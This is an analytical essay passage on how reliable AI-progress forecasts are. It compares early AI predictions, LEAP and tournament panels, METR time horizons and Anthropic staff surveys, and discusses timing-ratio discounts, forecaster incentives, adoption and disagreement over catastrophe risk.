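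In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 or 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's model Mythos on May 8, before the survey closed. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so much of the advance may already have happened when the panelists answered.

Their forecast for 2026 also fits badly with their longer-term one. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert expected that in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. They may have expected progress to slow, or they may not have compared their two answers.

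Some of this evidence is biased toward events that happened sooner than forecast. If an event comes early, the forecast can be scored right away, but if it comes late, the forecast stays open until its deadline. In 2026 it was possible to know that the panel had been too slow about a Millennium problem, but learning that it had been too fast would have taken until the end of 2040. The benchmark questions avoid this bias because they asked about scores on fixed dates, and the forecasts for them were also too slow.

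Leaders of AI companies have sometimes erred the other way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. It was not doing so across the industry by that September. Anthropic reported a share of over 90 percent for its own code in September 2026, a year after his deadline, as Infobae described that October in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...". Anthropic is also the company where one would expect AI to reach that share first.

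### The case for discounting short forecasts

Simon, Minsky and Good knew as much about AI as anyone alive, but the advances they expected within ten to thirty years took much longer or had still not happened by 2026. They could point to real programs, but they misjudged work they had not yet tried, and examining those programs could not have shown them what was missing. People who expect AGI by 2030 may be making the same mistake, and they have more money at stake than the earlier forecasters did. Muehlhauser had often heard people conclude from this history that AI has been overhyped before and that current forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

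How large the discount should be depends on how often experts gave short forecasts when the machine was in fact far away. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, 27 percent of researchers expected human-level machines within twenty years, and they were wrong. Suppose that 80 percent of researchers would say "within twenty years" if it were true. Hearing one of them say so should then multiply the odds by

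$$\frac{0.80}{0.27} \approx 3,$$

which raises a 20 percent probability to 43 percent. The forecast is weak evidence, but it is still evidence. If we count only Simon, Minsky and Good, the rate of false alarms is 100 percent, and their successors' forecasts tell us nothing at all. But people remember those three because they made bold forecasts, so they cannot show how often experts in general raised false alarms.

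Muehlhauser's history also weakens the idea that AI researchers kept making the same mistake. He dates the peak of hype to between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early failures had embarrassed the field. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about programs for narrow commercial jobs. About 70 percent of the dated forecasts in the collection he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He knew of no survey of experts between 1972 and 2005.

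If researchers had already become more cautious after 1973, discounting their forecasts today may correct for the same error twice. Results since 2021 suggest that they had, because on most of the questions scored so far, experts predicted slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, discounting the specialists' forecasts would have meant moving toward those of the superforecasters, who did worse on AI.

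A skeptic can answer that these forecasts were mostly about narrow tests a few years ahead, while the founders were wrong about the step from narrow successes to general ability. Forecasters can underestimate progress on narrow tests and still overestimate progress toward general ability. AI won a gold medal at the olympiad sooner than almost anyone expected, and it could still take decades to do every office job well. Assuming that general ability will soon follow from success on benchmarks is Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy, as it was to assume that good translation would soon follow from a program with 250 words.

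That answer was stronger in 2022 than it is now. The Logic Theorist proved theorems that were already in a textbook, whereas current systems have proved some that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. AI also does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. A later company filing put daily output per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at over 45 times the 2024 level. The amount of code is a poor measure of scientific progress, since a program can be longer without being better. But Simon had nothing comparable in 1957, when no program could do a programmer's job at all.

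Measured trends are another advantage, though their record is mixed, since Moore's projection succeeded and the nuclear projections failed. METR's time horizons resemble Moore's case in that they measure what machines can do rather than what customers plan to buy. But Moore had checked the physical limits, whereas nobody has shown that time horizons can grow from a few hours to a year without meeting an obstacle.

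The failure of early forecasts is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of a date, but it gives little reason to add decades to every forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon.

### Applying a timing ratio of 4

Simon's chess forecast has a timing ratio of 4. If someone says at the end of 2026 that AGI is ten years away, applying that ratio moves the date from 2036 to 2066. Other cases from the record give very different dates.

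| Case | Timing ratio | When a ten-year forecast would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: important theorem, if only the proofs of 2026 count | 6.9 | 2095 |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 4.0 | 2066 |
| Middle value of the twelve early AI forecasts | At least 2.7 | 2053 or later |
| Turing: five-minute conversation test | 1.5 | 2041 |
| Moore: components on a chip | 1.1 | 2037 |
| Szilard: Soviet bomb | 0.64 | 2033 |
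| CIA, July 1948: Soviet bomb | 0.23 | 2029 |
| LEAP: Millennium Prize Problem | About 0.1 | 2028 |

The last ratio assumes the panel thought a solution was equally likely in every year, which puts the median wait at about eleven years. The row for the twelve early forecasts uses the minimum ratio for any forecast whose event had not happened.

None of these cases closely matches forecasting advanced AI. Simon and Newell's four predictions came from a single speech, so they count for less than four independent failures. The Soviet bomb was a copy of something that already existed, whereas nobody has built AGI. Turing's forecast may be the closest match, since it concerned a general ability in machines and he knew that the programming had hardly begun, but it is only one forecast, with a generous standard of success.

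Multiplying current forecasts by 4 also adds more years to the cautious ones than to the bold ones, even though cautious forecasters have recently made the larger errors. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the boldest forecast, was a little over two years away when he made it. Multiplying by 4 makes that about nine years, or 2035, which adds seven years. The LEAP experts' more cautious 24 years become 96, or 2122, which adds 72.

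It makes more sense to use several ratios and weight each one. Someone might give a 25 percent weight to a ratio of 0.5, 50 percent to 1.5 and 25 percent to 4. A ten-year forecast then becomes a 25 percent chance of about 2031, a 50 percent chance of about 2041 and a 25 percent chance of about 2066. The weights are a matter of judgment, but at least other people can see and argue about them.

### The forecasters' positions then and now

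Most of the early AI scientists worked at universities and research institutes, often with military money, and a bold forecast could help them win a grant. The sums are now far larger. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. Forecasts of rapid progress support both its share price and its warnings. Employees who own shares gain if investors believe such forecasts, which is a reason to be careful with the 91 percent but doesn't show that the employees are wrong. The scientists who predicted a short atomic monopoly also had a motive, and their estimates were more accurate.

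Outside forecasters face such pressures too. Muehlhauser did his study for a grantmaker investigating the risks of advanced AI, and people who study those risks have more work if the risks seem near. Economists and superforecasters are known for being level-headed, and protecting that reputation may make them slow to accept that something unusual is happening.

Secrecy affects AI forecasts differently than it affected estimates of the Soviet bomb. In 1948, Groves was using American secrets to judge a foreign program he could not see. People at AI companies know about their own unreleased models, much as the Los Alamos physicists in 1944 knew about the bomb they were building, and that knowledge is direct evidence about what the next public models will do. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. *When AI builds itself* included internal data that Anthropic had not reported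 before, but a company can release only the figures that suit it.

Access to secrets cannot explain the whole gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, because the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They differed more in their experience of using it. Sacher and colleagues found that 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. Employees may be seeing benefits that everyone will see later, or they may be generalizing from programming, which suits AI unusually well.

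The clearest improvement since the 1960s is that many forecasters now state probabilities. Michie apparently did not ask his 67 computer scientists how confident they were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel collected probabilities for precisely worded questions, and anyone can check the results.

Readers also check the questions. After publication, a blogger called titotal and other readers found that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had misdescribed the answers to one question. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of progress, but the report treated their answers as ordinary probabilities. The two can differ greatly. A panelist who is certain that 30 percent of the panel will call progress rapid would answer 30 percent, but would see almost no chance that most of the panel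 will say so. The institute corrected its report. Gordon and Helmer had no readers in 1964 who could get their ambiguous questions fixed within weeks.

Scoring of AI forecasts is still incomplete. The most influential people, such as the heads of AI companies, mostly forecast in interviews and essays, without giving probabilities. Long-range forecasts also remain untested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months, partly to learn whose longer forecasts deserve more weight. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The next test comes in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance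 and specialists 9 percent.

### Capability, adoption and harm

Simon was wrong about what machines could do by 1980 and right that people would still have jobs. Current forecasts can also be right about AI's abilities and wrong about its effects, or the reverse, so predicting that AI will be able to do some kind of work is not enough to predict how many people will use it or what will happen to them.

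LEAP's experts treat these as separate questions. The panel rates AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of 1 to 10, which puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave a 70 percent chance of level 8 or higher and a 35 percent chance of level 9 or higher. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them must expect AI to change society enormously before it can do every office job, or at least before most of the panel agrees that it can.

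Capability forecasts usually leave out adoption. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Fortune, 2026) points out that even amazing models will have little economic effect if nobody uses them, while fast adoption could put many people out of work. Nuclear excavation failed at adoption. AI has already been widely adopted, with more than a billion users, but using a chatbot is a much smaller change than handing a job over to AI.

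Anthropic's survey asked about several of these steps. More than half of its staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model. According to Park, the median answers implied economic growth of 17.1 percent in 2030 for staff and 5.4 percent for the public. These rates depend on the model as well as on the answers, since respondents did not forecast growth themselves. Fortune reports that the economist Ben Moll is among those who doubt that growth will be so dramatic.

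Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about how capable AI will become than about how it would affect jobs. Their disagreement about capability will be easy to settle, because by 2030 everyone will know how much of the work AI can do. Knowing that won't settle whether their shared view of unemployment is right, and the automation scare of the early 1960s shows that a widely shared view of that kind can be wrong.

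Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to test. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion with incentives to persuade barely changed either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views of long-term risk, so that accuracy does not show whom to believe.

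In a later and smaller study, a group of worried specialists put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a group of skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Suppose the century ends without one. The skeptics had given that outcome a 99.88 percent chance and the worried group 80 percent, so it would shift the odds toward the skeptics by a factor of only

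$$\frac{0.9988}{0.80} \approx 1.25.$$

Someone who started out thinking the two groups were equally likely to be right would be 56 percent sure at the end of the century that the skeptics were right. People who must decide what to do about the risk before then will have to judge the arguments, as Bethe and Konopinski did when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.
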